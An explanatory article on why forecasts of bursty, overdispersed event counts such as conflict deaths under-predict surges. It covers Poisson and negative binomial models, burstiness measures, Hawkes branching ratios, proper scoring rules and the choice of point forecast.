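# Forecasting overdispersed and bursty event counts: why models under-predict surges and how to evaluate them

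## Event counts, bursts and what it means to under-predict them

An event count is the number of events of one kind in a fixed interval and place, such as deaths in battle per country and month, admissions to a hospital per day, or earthquakes per region and year. People who forecast conflict, disease, natural hazards or software flaws work with series of such counts, many of which stay at or near zero for long stretches and then jump. Forecasts tend to be too low when the jump comes, and users then complain that the model under-predicted. That complaint can mean several things, and in one sense it can be true of a good model.

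Conflict deaths are a convenient first case. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records deaths in organised violence around the world. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a forecasting project of peace researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, totals these deaths by month for countries and for grid cells about 55 km across near the equator. VIEWS invited outside teams to forecast these counts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months and as many as 99% of grid-cell-months are zero. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), one of the competing teams, worked with 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East. In the average month of their training data, fewer than 0.4% of these cells, or at most about 50, had any deaths.

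Counts in the nonzero months vary enormously. Hegre and colleagues plot them on a logarithmic axis, which compresses large values, and the distribution is still heavily skewed. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a forecasting model on the year from August 2024 to July 2025, counts 77 countries with at least one conflict death. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths and Mexico, sixth on the list, had 10,029. Totals can also change fast. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, reports about 76,500 deaths in 2025 from one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians by governments or organised groups. This was the highest level since 1994 and an increase of more than 400% in one year.

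### The Poisson benchmark

The Poisson distribution is the usual baseline for counts. It describes events that arrive independently at a constant rate. If μ is the expected count, the probability of exactly y events is e^(−μ) μ^y / y!. So μ determines the whole distribution, including the variance, which equals the mean.

Real counts often vary more than a Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence* (2026) reports it in malaria cases and notes that Poisson regression often describes the mean well but underestimates the variance. Huang, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection*, found the same problem in weekly counts of political events taken from news reports. Many of their series were long runs of zeros with rare bursts, and they warn that Poisson assumptions often understate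 the uncertainty about large values.

The conflict data vary far more than a Poisson distribution would allow. A Poisson distribution with 87% zeros has a mean of about 0.14 and would produce three or more deaths in roughly one of every 2,500 country-months, or about once a year worldwide. Ukraine alone averaged more than 4,700 deaths a month in the year just mentioned. Part of this gap comes from pooling, since peaceful countries and countries at war have different rates, and mixing them raises the variance even if each country's count is Poisson. But a single series can also be overdispersed, as two invented examples show.

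| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady series | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Bursty series | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both series have 40 events in ten weeks, so both have a mean of 4. The variance is the sum of each week's squared distance from 4, divided by nine (one less than the number of weeks, the usual correction for a small sample). The squares add up to 36 in the steady series and 504 in the bursty one, so the variances are 4 and 56. The variance-to-mean ratio is therefore 1 for the steady series, which is the Poisson value, and 14 for the bursty one. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, the probability of 22 or more events in a week is about one in 2.9 billion.

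The ratio measures how uneven the counts are, but not whether the busy weeks occur close together. Shuffling the ten weeks of the bursty series leaves the ratio at 14, even if the weeks with 22 and 13 events end up far apart.

### Measuring bursts by waiting times

Where the exact times of events are available, the gaps between them are another place to look for bursts. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and memory in complex systems*, proposed an index that uses only the mean m and the standard deviation σ of these waiting times:

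B = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

If events are evenly spaced, σ is zero and B is −1. If they come at random at a constant rate, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so B is 0. B is near 1 when σ is far larger than m, as happens when many very short gaps are mixed with a few very long ones. Goh and Barabási found that B was about −0.69 for healthy heartbeats, close to 0 for the gaps between occurrences of the same letter in *David Copperfield*, and clearly positive for e-mails, phone calls and library loans.

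Suppose five waiting times are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 26 days. Their mean is 6 and their standard deviation (dividing by five rather than four) is 10, so B is 4/16, or 0.25. This is close to the maximum for five waiting times, although it looks like mild burstiness. In *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, Kim and Jo (2016) showed that with n events, σ/m cannot exceed the square root of n − 1, which limits B to 0.33 for five events and 0.5 for ten. A series with few events will therefore tend to look less bursty than a long one, even if the same process produced both. Kim and Jo offer a corrected index that can reach 1 at any n. On their scale, a B of 0.33 becomes 0.64 for ten events but only 0.35 for a thousand. This matters for conflict or disaster data, where most places have few events.

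Goh and Barabási point out two further limits of B. A value of 0 does not prove that the events are Poisson, because other distributions of waiting times can have σ equal to m. B also ignores the order of the waiting times. When they rearranged the waiting times of a random series so that short ones followed short ones, the series looked strongly bursty but B stayed the same. They therefore pair B with a memory coefficient, the correlation between each waiting time and the next. Earthquakes in Japan showed both burstiness and memory, while e-mail and phone records had a high B and little memory. Neither measure identifies a cause, though one common candidate is self-excitation, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events.

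### One number or a whole distribution

A point forecast is a single number, usually the mean or median of the possible counts. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible count. VIEWS asked entrants to its competition for distributions, and Hegre and colleagues explain why by comparing two forecasts. One gives a 99% chance of zero deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and the other gives a 40% chance of zero deaths and a 60% chance of one. They say both have a mean of 1.2, but the second has a mean of 0.6. Changing its one death to two makes the means equal, which illustrates their point that very different distributions can have the same mean.

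With this change, anyone who sees only the mean can't tell the two forecasts apart. One describes a place that is almost certainly quiet but has a small chance of catastrophe, and the other describes a place where a little violence is likely and a lot is ruled out. Their variance-to-mean ratios are about 119 and 0.8, respectively. Reporting medians would be worse, because the medians are 0 and 2, so the place at risk of 120 deaths gets the lower number. Hegre and colleagues argue that this situation is typical in early warning. Point forecasts cluster around zero in places that have had little violence so far, which is where a warning would be most useful.

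Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and the frequencies later observed. For example, of the months given a 10% chance of any deaths, about one in ten should have some. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, so a forecast of 0 to 5 deaths is sharper than one of 0 to 500. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. They recommend the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

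They want both because of a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. One imaginary forecaster knew the current state of the weather and used it correctly, while another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The standard check of calibration did not distinguish between them. Similarly, a conflict forecaster who repeats the historical frequencies every month may be well calibrated but no help at all with timing.

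Comparing forecasters on both qualities at once requires a score. The score should be proper, meaning that its expected value is best when forecasters report the distribution they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the problem to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. An improper score can reward forecasters for understating the chance of a rare surge. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a surge and 0 for none. A forecaster who believes a surge has a 10% chance then expects a penalty of 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero.

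### Three complaints in one phrase

The two earlier forecasts both had a mean of 1.2. If the month brings 120 deaths, both point forecasts are too low by 118.8, and a user who saw only the point forecasts would judge them equally wrong. But the first forecast gave this outcome a 1% probability, so if a hundred places get that forecast and one of them has 120 deaths, the forecaster has made no mistake. The second forecast gave the outcome no probability, so a single such month is enough to refute it.

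It is not by itself evidence of a fault that **the point forecast was below the outcome**, though this is the most common complaint. In the bursty series above, a forecaster who knew the right mean would forecast 4 every week, which would be too low by 18 and 9 in the two big weeks and too high in the other eight. Using the 2024 figure for one-sided violence as the forecast for 2025 gave less than a fifth of the eventual total, but we can't tell from that shortfall alone whether better information or a better model would have come closer. A handful of missed surges is not enough to show that a point forecast of the mean is at fault, but it is at fault if it is too low on average over many cases, including quiet ones.

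A second complaint is that **outcomes exceeded the upper quantile too often**. The 95% quantile is the smallest count with at most a 5% forecast chance of being exceeded. Over 100 forecasts, outcomes should exceed it about five times, or somewhat less often, because counts are whole numbers and the chance of exceeding the quantile is seldom exactly 5%. If they exceed it twelve times, the distributions were too narrow at the top, though twelve exceedances within one burst are weaker evidence than twelve scattered ones. Weather forecasters run a similar check on intervals, where a calibrated 90% interval should contain about 90% of outcomes (*AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). When counts are mostly zero, the lower end of such an interval is usually zero, so outcomes can fall outside it only by being too high.

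Under-prediction can also mean that **the stated probability of a surge was too low**. To check this, one fixes a threshold in advance, say 100 deaths in a month, and compares the forecast probabilities of reaching it with how often it is reached. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 country-months a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, about ten should reach it. If 40 do, the forecaster understated the risk by a factor of four.

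Either of these last two findings is enough to show a fault, because each compares the forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened. They usually occur together, but not always. Suppose weekly forecasts have a 95% quantile of 8, and counts exceed it in one week out of twenty, as they should. If the forecasts put nearly all of the remaining 5% on counts of 9 or 10, but those weeks have 20 or 30 events, the forecast probability of a large surge is still far too low.

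Ordinary calibration checks can miss this. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that are calibrated in the standard sense but unreliable for extreme events, and proposes a separate notion of calibration for the tail, the part of the distribution with the largest values. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) splits that notion into two conditions, one on the probability of crossing the threshold and one on the distribution of sizes above it. A forecaster can meet the first condition and fail the second, as in the example with the quantile of 8.

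Even forecasts that pass all these tests may leave room for improvement. Someone with more information could perhaps have given the surge a 30% chance where the forecaster gave it 1%. Mittermaier and colleagues use the standard terms "epistemic uncertainty" for what better data or models could in principle reduce, and "aleatoric uncertainty" for chance that no forecaster can remove. They doubt that anyone can separate the two cleanly in conflict forecasting. Some of what looks like chance may only reflect missing data, for instance about the motives of the people who decide whether to fight.

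## How one event leading to another produces overdispersion

Event counts can vary more than a Poisson distribution allows because the rate of events differs between places or changes over time, or because events trigger one another. The two mechanisms can produce the same mean and variance, and sometimes the same full distribution of counts, but they can require very different forecasts after a surge.

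### Rates that vary

Suppose that a count Y has a Poisson distribution whose rate Λ is itself random, with mean μ. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y in two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Λ)] + Var(E[Y | Λ])

The first term is the average variance of the count at a given rate, and the second is the variance that comes from changes in the rate. At a given rate Λ, a Poisson count has mean and variance Λ. So the first term is μ, the second is Var(Λ), and any variation in the rate makes the count overdispersed.

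Statisticians often give the rate Λ a gamma distribution, which is skewed and allows only positive values. Lawless (1987) writes Λ as μ times a random factor with mean 1 and variance α, so Var(Λ) is αμ². If the factor is gamma-distributed, Y is negative binomial with variance μ + αμ², and its variance-to-mean ratio is 1 + αμ. For the invented bursty series with a mean of 4 and a variance of 56, α would be 3.25.

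### Events that trigger further events

The usual model of self-excitation is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Its intensity at time t is

λ(t) = ν + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here ν is a constant background rate, the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all past events, and g is the extra rate an event causes, which depends on the time since that event. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, describes the use of this model for earthquakes, crime and infectious disease.

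Hawkes and David Oakes showed in 1974 that the process is equivalent to a set of family trees. Events called "immigrants" arrive independently at the rate ν. Every event, immigrant or not, then has a Poisson number of direct offspring with mean n, the branching ratio, which equals the area under g. The shape of g determines how soon the offspring arrive. As long as n is below 1, each family eventually dies out.

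Let R be the long-run mean rate of events. Immigrants contribute ν to R, and events triggered by earlier events contribute nR. So R = ν + nR, which gives R = ν/(1 − n).

Now let S be the size of a cluster, meaning one immigrant and all its descendants. The immigrant has K direct offspring, and each of them starts a family with the same distribution as S:

S = 1 + S₁ + … + S_K

Taking means gives E[S] = 1 + nE[S], so the mean cluster size is 1/(1 − n). The sum of a Poisson number of independent terms has a variance equal to the Poisson mean times the mean square of one term. If V is the variance of S, the mean square of S is V + 1/(1 − n)², so V = n[V + 1/(1 − n)²], which gives V = n/(1 − n)³.

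S follows the Borel distribution, in which a cluster has size k with probability e^(−nk)(nk)^(k−1)/k!. In *Quantifying uncertainty in a predictive model for popularity dynamics*, O'Brien, Aleta and colleagues (2020) derived an equation for the number of posts that descend from one comment in an online discussion. Once the discussion has ended, the solution is also the Borel distribution.

The last step goes from clusters to counts. In a window much longer than a typical cluster, nearly all clusters fall entirely inside or entirely outside. The count is then a sum of a Poisson number of clusters, so its variance-to-mean ratio is E[S²]/E[S]. The mean square of S is n/(1 − n)³ + 1/(1 − n)², which simplifies to 1/(1 − n)³. Dividing by the mean, 1/(1 − n), leaves

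variance-to-mean ratio = 1/(1 − n)²

| Branching ratio n | Immigrants that trigger nothing | Mean cluster size | Standard deviation of cluster size | Long-window variance-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 30 | 100 |

At n = 0.9, two in five immigrants trigger no further events, yet the mean cluster has ten events. The standard deviation of cluster size is three times the mean, and most events belong to a few large clusters.

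Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, rearranged the last formula to estimate n from counts alone, as 1 minus the square root of the mean-to-variance ratio. The bursty series has a variance 14 times its mean, which gives an n of about 0.73. This estimate would probably be too low even if the series came from a Hawkes process, because the burst lasts several weeks and one-week windows cut it into pieces. Hardiman and Bouchaud show that short windows generally lead to underestimates. According to *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026), this bias shrinks very slowly as the windows lengthen if the effect of an event fades very slowly.

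Small errors in n matter far more when n is near 1. Raising n from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the long-window ratio from 4 to 4.9, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes the ratio from 100 to 400 and doubles the mean number of events per immigrant. n is also hardest to estimate near 1. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, proves that the amount of information N events provide about the relative size of the gap 1 − n depends on N(1 − n)². When this product is about 1, the data do not determine the gap. The product is 1 for a million events at n = 0.999 and for a hundred events at n = 0.9. Many places with recurrent violence have no more than a hundred recorded attacks, so an estimate of 0.9 from such a record is little help in judging how large the next surge could be.

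### The same counts, different forecasts

In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920), Greenwood and Yule studied people who had several accidents or attacks of a disease. A worker with four accidents may have been accident-prone from the start, or the first accident may have made the others more likely. In 1943 William Feller called the first case apparent contagion and the second true contagion, and pointed out that a table of counts may not be enough to tell them apart.

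In one case, even the exact times of the events cannot distinguish contagion, where each accident raises the risk of another, from fixed differences between workers. Suppose each worker has a constant accident rate drawn from a gamma distribution with mean μ and variance αμ². After k accidents in a time t, the best estimate of a worker's rate is μ(1 + αk)/(1 + αμt). This estimate rises linearly with k, exactly as it would if each accident added to the risk. *Polya-Lundberg Process*, an encyclopaedia article, describes this process both as a Poisson process with a random rate and as the limit of a model of contagion. The two descriptions give identical forecasts, but preventing the first accident lowers the later risk only if the contagion is real.

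Forecasts do differ when the effect of an event wears off, as in a Hawkes process with n below 1. Suppose weekly counts across many places have a mean of 4 and a variance of 56, and the first week on record in one place brings 22 events. Three models that all have this mean and variance give the following expected counts:

| Reason for the extra variance | Next week | In half a year | In a year |
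|---|---|---|---|
| Every week has a new, independent gamma rate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Every place has its own constant gamma rate | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Each event triggers 0.964 others on average, all in the following week | 21 | 11 | 7 |

A forecaster who knew only the mean and variance could not choose between 4 and 21 for the next week, but the time order of the counts would help. If the rate is drawn independently each week, a busy week doesn't help predict the next. If each place has its own constant rate, the counts within a place are Poisson, with no extra variance. If events trigger other events, the counts within a place do have extra variance, busy weeks cluster together, and activity falls gradually after a surge.

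Longer windows also help distinguish the two models. With independent weekly rates, the variance-to-mean ratio stays at 14 no matter how many weeks are added together. In the triggering model, the ratio is 14 for one week and rises towards about 756 as weeks are added, because a single week covers only a small part of a typical cluster.

### Why a drifting background looks like triggering

These checks work less well if the background rate changes slowly. Busy weeks then follow busy weeks even though no event causes another. Suppose a quiet spell averages 50 independent events a day, a busy spell of the same length averages 150, and an analyst treats the whole record as one process with a constant background. The mean daily count is 100 and the variance is 100 + 2,500, so the variance is 26 times the mean. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula then gives n = 0.80, although the true value is zero.

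More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, joined two series simulated with n = 0.5 and fitted a single Hawkes model with a constant background. The estimate of n rose to 0.9 when the two background rates differed by 40%, and to 1 when they differed by 60%. With a constant background, only triggering can account for the busier stretch, and because that stretch is long, the fitted triggering has to be strong and long-lasting.

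The obvious remedy is to let the background rate vary. Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, tried this on price movements in Nikkei 225 mini futures, contracts on the Japanese stock index, over 122 trading sessions in the first half of 2016. The average n was 0.81 in their best model with a constant background and 0.41 in their best model with a flexible one. The corresponding long-window variance-to-mean ratios are about 28 and 3. The flexible model also fitted better and passed a statistical check that the constant one failed. On 28 April 2016, when the Bank of Japan disappointed traders by leaving its policy unchanged, a model whose background could change slope only every two hours gave an n of 0.91, while the flexible model gave 0.48. Much of what looked like traders reacting to one another that day was probably a reaction to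 the news.

But a flexible background can also fit clustering that triggering caused. To separate the two from event times alone, we have to assume that the background changes more slowly than events trigger each other. Outside information, such as the time of an announcement or a record of who infected whom, is better where it exists.

### Terrorism, disease and earthquakes

Porter and White (2012), in *Self-Exciting Hurdle Models for Terrorist Activity*, analysed daily counts of terrorist attacks in Indonesia, including what is now Timor-Leste. Between 1994 and 2000 there were 250 attacks, and 93.8% of days had none. A fitted Poisson distribution implied practically no days with three or more attacks, but there were 12 such days, including one with 36 attacks. The negative binomial fit much better, though a goodness-of-fit test still rejected it.

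Porter and White then checked whether the days with attacks were clustered more than a long-term trend and a yearly cycle would produce, and found that they were, by a wide margin compared with 1,000 simulations. This is good evidence that the days were not independent, but weaker evidence that one attack led to another. The trend was a smooth curve over seven years, so a few months of heightened conflict could also have produced such clusters.

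For disease, contact tracing sometimes provides a direct check. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) studied the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea. He calculated the probability that each case had infected each later one and allowed n to change over time. In one group of hospital cases n was about 3.9, while for people who fell ill from 28 May onward it was below 1. These results matched the contact-tracing data. Daily cases had not yet peaked on 28 May, so a forecaster looking only at the counts would have seen a growing outbreak.

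An n above 1 is possible for a while but cannot last, because the expected number of events would grow exponentially. Sornette cites estimates of up to about 1.2 for several regions of California, from a version of the Hawkes model that seismologists use for aftershocks. He warns that incomplete earthquake catalogues can bias such estimates. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) notes that wrongly assuming a constant background rate has also led to false conclusions that n is close to 1 for earthquakes.

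### The dispute over financial markets

The longest argument about whether n is close to 1, a state that physicists call critical, has been about financial markets. Prices change thousands of times a day, so a shortage of data is not the main difficulty. Filimonov and Sornette (2012) started the argument by estimating that outside information caused 70% of price changes in S&P 500 futures in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 on. In a Hawkes process with a constant background rate and n below 1, n is also the share of events that other events triggered, so these estimates imply that n rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7.

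Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) disagreed in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*. They allowed the effect of a price change to last for days and found n = 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. They concluded that markets had always been critical and that only the speed of the reactions had changed. When Hardiman and Bouchaud estimated n from means and variances, their estimates also approached 1 as the windows grew. They acknowledged that this method treats slow changes in activity as triggering, and that the conclusion holds only if markets are Hawkes processes.

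Filimonov and Sornette replied with a simulation that kept the actual number of price changes on each trading day but placed them at random times within that day, so that no change triggered another. The n fitted over two-month windows was still around 1 for most of the period from 1998 to 2012, and the standard test of fit did not detect the error. The simulation shows that we should expect an estimate around 1 whether or not markets are critical, though it doesn't prove that the true n was low.

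Later work that lets the background rate vary mostly supports the sceptics. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) strongly rejected n = 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that assuming a constant background adds little to the estimate of n over windows of up to two hours, but as much as 0.3 over several days. But *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) reports that activity dies down after large price jumps as expected if n were close to 1.

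Short episodes with n above 1 could also explain the high estimates. Sornette simulated series in which n was 0.65 except during one episode, when it was 1.35. The average of n over time was 0.79, but fitting a model with a constant n typically gave 0.96. A forecaster who used 0.96 would expect too much triggering in quiet times and too little during the surge.

Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, shows that the estimate of n still depends heavily on how often the analyst lets the background rate change. For Intel shares in May 2017, the estimate was 0.18 when the background could change every five minutes, 0.44 when it could change every half hour and 0.74 when it was constant within each day. Two standard model-selection criteria ranked different versions best. In every version, each price change triggered about 0.10 further changes within a second. These data therefore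 determine the short-run reaction well, but not the total, n, used in the formula 1/(1 − n)².

Even the short-run figure depends on what counts as an event. About half of the raw price changes in Lee's data were artefacts lasting around a millisecond, many of which arose because exchanges reported a single move at slightly different times. Including them roughly tripled the apparent triggering within a second. Duplicates could have the same effect in other datasets, for example if two news reports of the same attack are counted as two events.

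## Why even a correct point forecast lies below most surges

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how one event leads to another would issue point forecasts that are too low before most surges. Some of this shortfall is arithmetic and unavoidable. The rest depends on which summary of the possible counts the forecaster reports and how well anyone can estimate it from past data.

### Good forecasts vary less than outcomes

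Let Y be the count and X everything the forecaster knows in advance. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is E[Y | X], the mean count given that information. The law of total variance, applied earlier to random rates, now reads

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term is the variance of the forecasts and the second is the average variance that remains around them. Unless X determines Y completely, the second term is positive, so the best forecasts vary less than the outcomes. The less X helps predict Y, the less the forecasts vary, and if X doesn't help at all, the best forecast is the same number every time.

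Suppose monthly counts are Poisson, with a rate that varies by month and has a gamma distribution with mean m = 2 and shape k = 0.5 (k is 1/α in the earlier notation for the negative binomial). The variance of the rate is m²/k, or 8, and Poisson variation adds 2, so the counts have a variance of 10. A forecaster who knows each month's rate issues forecasts with a variance of 8. If another forecaster's information accounts for 30% of the variance in the counts, the best forecasts have a variance of 3. A forecaster who knows only m should forecast 2 every month.

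Stretching flat forecasts until they vary as much as the data makes them less accurate. The forecaster whose forecasts explain 30% of the variance has a mean squared error of 7. Stretching those forecasts around their mean until their variance is also 10 raises the error to about 9, which is not much better than the 10 from forecasting 2 every month.

Point forecasts also become flatter at longer lead times, because information about the present becomes less useful for prediction. In the earlier triggering example, after a week with 22 events, the expected count was 21 for the next week but only 7 for a week one year later.

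### The error measure determines the best number

A skewed distribution can have several reasonable point forecasts that are far apart. Suppose a place has a 90% chance of no deaths next month and a 10% chance of 100. The mean is 10 and the median is 0. Many forecasters work instead with log(1 + y), where y is the number of deaths, because it is defined at zero and compresses large values. In this example, log(1 + y) is 0 with probability 90% and 4.62 with probability 10%, so its mean is 0.462. Converted back to deaths, that is e^0.462 − 1, or about 0.59.

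Each of the three numbers is the best forecast under one measure of error:

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error of log(1 + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (mean) | 900 | 18 | 5.67 |
| 0 (median) | 1,000 | 10 | 2.13 |
| 0.59 (log mean, converted back) | 989 | 10.5 | 1.92 |

The three forecasters assign the same probability to a surge. None of their forecasts is close to 100, but the mean rises in proportion to the chance of a surge, while the median stays at 0 until that chance reaches 50%. The log forecast doesn't reach 10 until the chance is about 52%, when the mean is 52.

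Stephan Kolassa made the general argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on a forecasting competition. A request for "the best forecast" is therefore incomplete unless it names an error measure. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price to show how badly this omission can distort a comparison of forecasters. One forecaster knew the process and always gave the true mean for the next day. Another, the "pessimist", always forecast 0.05, a twentieth of the long-run average. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist's mean absolute error was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.97. The knowledgeable forecaster could have reached 0.86 by reporting the median.

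The same thing happened in an earlier VIEWS conflict forecasting competition, where entrants forecast the change in log(1 + deaths). One of the scores added a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong, and no entry beat a forecast of "no change" on it. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, traced this to the score, which often rewards forecasts closer to zero than the forecaster's own mean or median. They built a simple predictive distribution from each country's last nine months and took two point forecasts from it, the mean and a value chosen to suit the direction score. Lower is better on both scores. The mean beat "no change" on squared error (0.575 against 0.800) but lost to it on the direction score (0.382 against 0.374). The value chosen to suit the direction score had the lowest direction score of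 the three, at 0.363.

Medians and log means also cause problems when users add up forecasts. Suppose 100 districts each face the 10% risk described above, independently of one another. The expected total is 1,000 deaths, but the medians add up to 0 and the log forecasts to 59. Only the means add up correctly. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes this point about retail sales, where a chain needs forecasts for single shops and for whole regions. A national forecast may therefore be too low entirely because it sums district medians or log means.

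Logs are still useful. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that an error in the log of an epidemic's size is an error in its growth rate, which may be what the modeller is trying to estimate. They score whole predictive distributions, and a proper score remains proper after a log transformation, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. But when forecasters report a single number, changing the scale changes which number they should report.

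### Converting log forecasts back to counts

A model fitted to logs forecasts the mean of the log. If log y has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then y is lognormal. Its median is e^μ, but its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so the mean is larger than the median by a factor of

exp(σ²/2)

This factor is 1.6 when σ is 1, 7.4 when σ is 2 and 90 when σ is 3. Taking the exponential of a log forecast gives the median. *Weekly sales forecasting using time series decomposition with irregular seasonality* does this deliberately for sales of Sony televisions, because the median needs no further adjustment. That is a fair choice if users know the forecast is a median, but users who mistake it for a mean will expect too few events, especially where the uncertainty is greatest.

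The standard correction multiplies the converted forecast by exp(σ²/2), with σ estimated from the model's errors, so small errors in σ have large effects. If the true σ is 2, an estimate of 1.8 makes the corrected forecast about a third too low, and an estimate of 2.2 makes it about 50% too high. The formula also assumes errors on the log scale are normal, which they cannot be when most counts are zero. In the example with 90% zeros, it raises the forecast from 0.59 to only 3.1, although the mean is 10.

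In 1983 the statistician Naihua Duan proposed "smearing", which does not assume normal errors. It multiplies the converted forecast by the average of the exponentiated errors. For log(1 + y), one then subtracts 1. In the same example this gives exactly 10. But the usual version applies one factor everywhere, which is right only if the errors have the same distribution everywhere. Suppose half of all places have a 2% chance of 100 deaths and the other half an 18% chance, and the model gets both log means right. A shared smearing factor then gives a forecast of 5.0 for the first group, above its true mean of 2, and 11.6 for the second, below its true mean of 18.

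Both methods also depend on the training data containing surges. Without them, the errors look small and the correction is too small. A model that forecasts the mean count directly avoids the conversion, but its training data must still include enough surges.

### Looking back from a surge

People usually check forecasts afterwards, by taking the months with surges and looking up what was forecast. Nearly all of those forecasts turn out to be too low, and they would be even if the forecasting model were correct.

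Return to the monthly counts with m = 2 and k = 0.5, and to the forecaster who knows every month's rate exactly. Among months with y events, the mean rate follows from the formula given earlier for workers' accident rates, which in this notation is

m(y + k)/(m + k)

This is the average forecast that the perfectly informed forecaster issued before months with y events. For y = 20 it is 16.4. A count of 20 can come from a rate of 25 in a month with fewer events than expected, or from a rate of 15 in a month with more, but rates of 15 are much more common. As a result, the true rate was below 20 in about five out of six months with 20 events. For months with no events, the average forecast was 0.4, which was too high.

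The gap grows as the forecaster's information gets worse. In this example the average forecast before a count of y is m + R²(y − m), where R² is the share of the variance in the counts that the forecasts account for. (The middle row assumes a forecaster who estimates the rate from a limited sample of counts.)

| What the forecaster knows | R² | Average forecast before a count of 20 |
|---|---|---|
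| The exact rate | 80% | 16.4 |
| A rough estimate of the rate | 30% | 7.4 |
| Only the long-run mean | 0% | 2.0 |

All three forecasters make the best use of what they know. The shortfall of 3.6 in the first row comes from Poisson chance, so no information about the rate could remove it. Most of the shortfall of 18 in the last row comes from uncertainty about the rate, which better data might reduce. We can't tell from the surges alone whether the third forecaster ignored available evidence or had none.

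This effect does not require skewness. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which forecasts and outcomes are both normally distributed around zero. The forecasts are ideal and account for a third of the variance, so the average forecast before an outcome of y is y/3. A forecaster who exaggerated every risk would have come closer in the extreme cases, so scoring only the surges rewards false alarms.

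### The dispute over fat tails

So far we have assumed that a good forecaster could know the mean, which may be too optimistic for some quantities. In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters published opposing essays on COVID-19 forecasts by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis with two statisticians. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) reports that both men thought forecasting had failed, but Ioannidis wanted better forecasts for policy, while Taleb rejected single-valued forecasts for such decisions altogether.

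Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, start from a lognormal distribution (σ of about 2) in which 85% of outcomes are below the mean and half are below 13% of it. They are mainly concerned with still heavier tails, where the probability of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as x^(−α). If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and a sample average never converges. If α is a little above 1, the mean exists but is very hard to estimate. They calculate that at an α of 1.13, an average would need 10^14 observations to be about as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, a rule that Cirillo repeats in a survey of the field, *Forecasting* (2020).

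They also explain that such tails can come from exponential growth. An epidemic that grows at rate r for a time t multiplies its initial size by e^(rt), so modest uncertainty about r becomes very large uncertainty about the final number of deaths. If total growth rt has an exponential distribution with mean b, the multiplier has a tail with α = 1/b, and the multiplier's mean is infinite when b is at least 1. In an earlier study of 72 epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb estimated that α for deaths was below 1.

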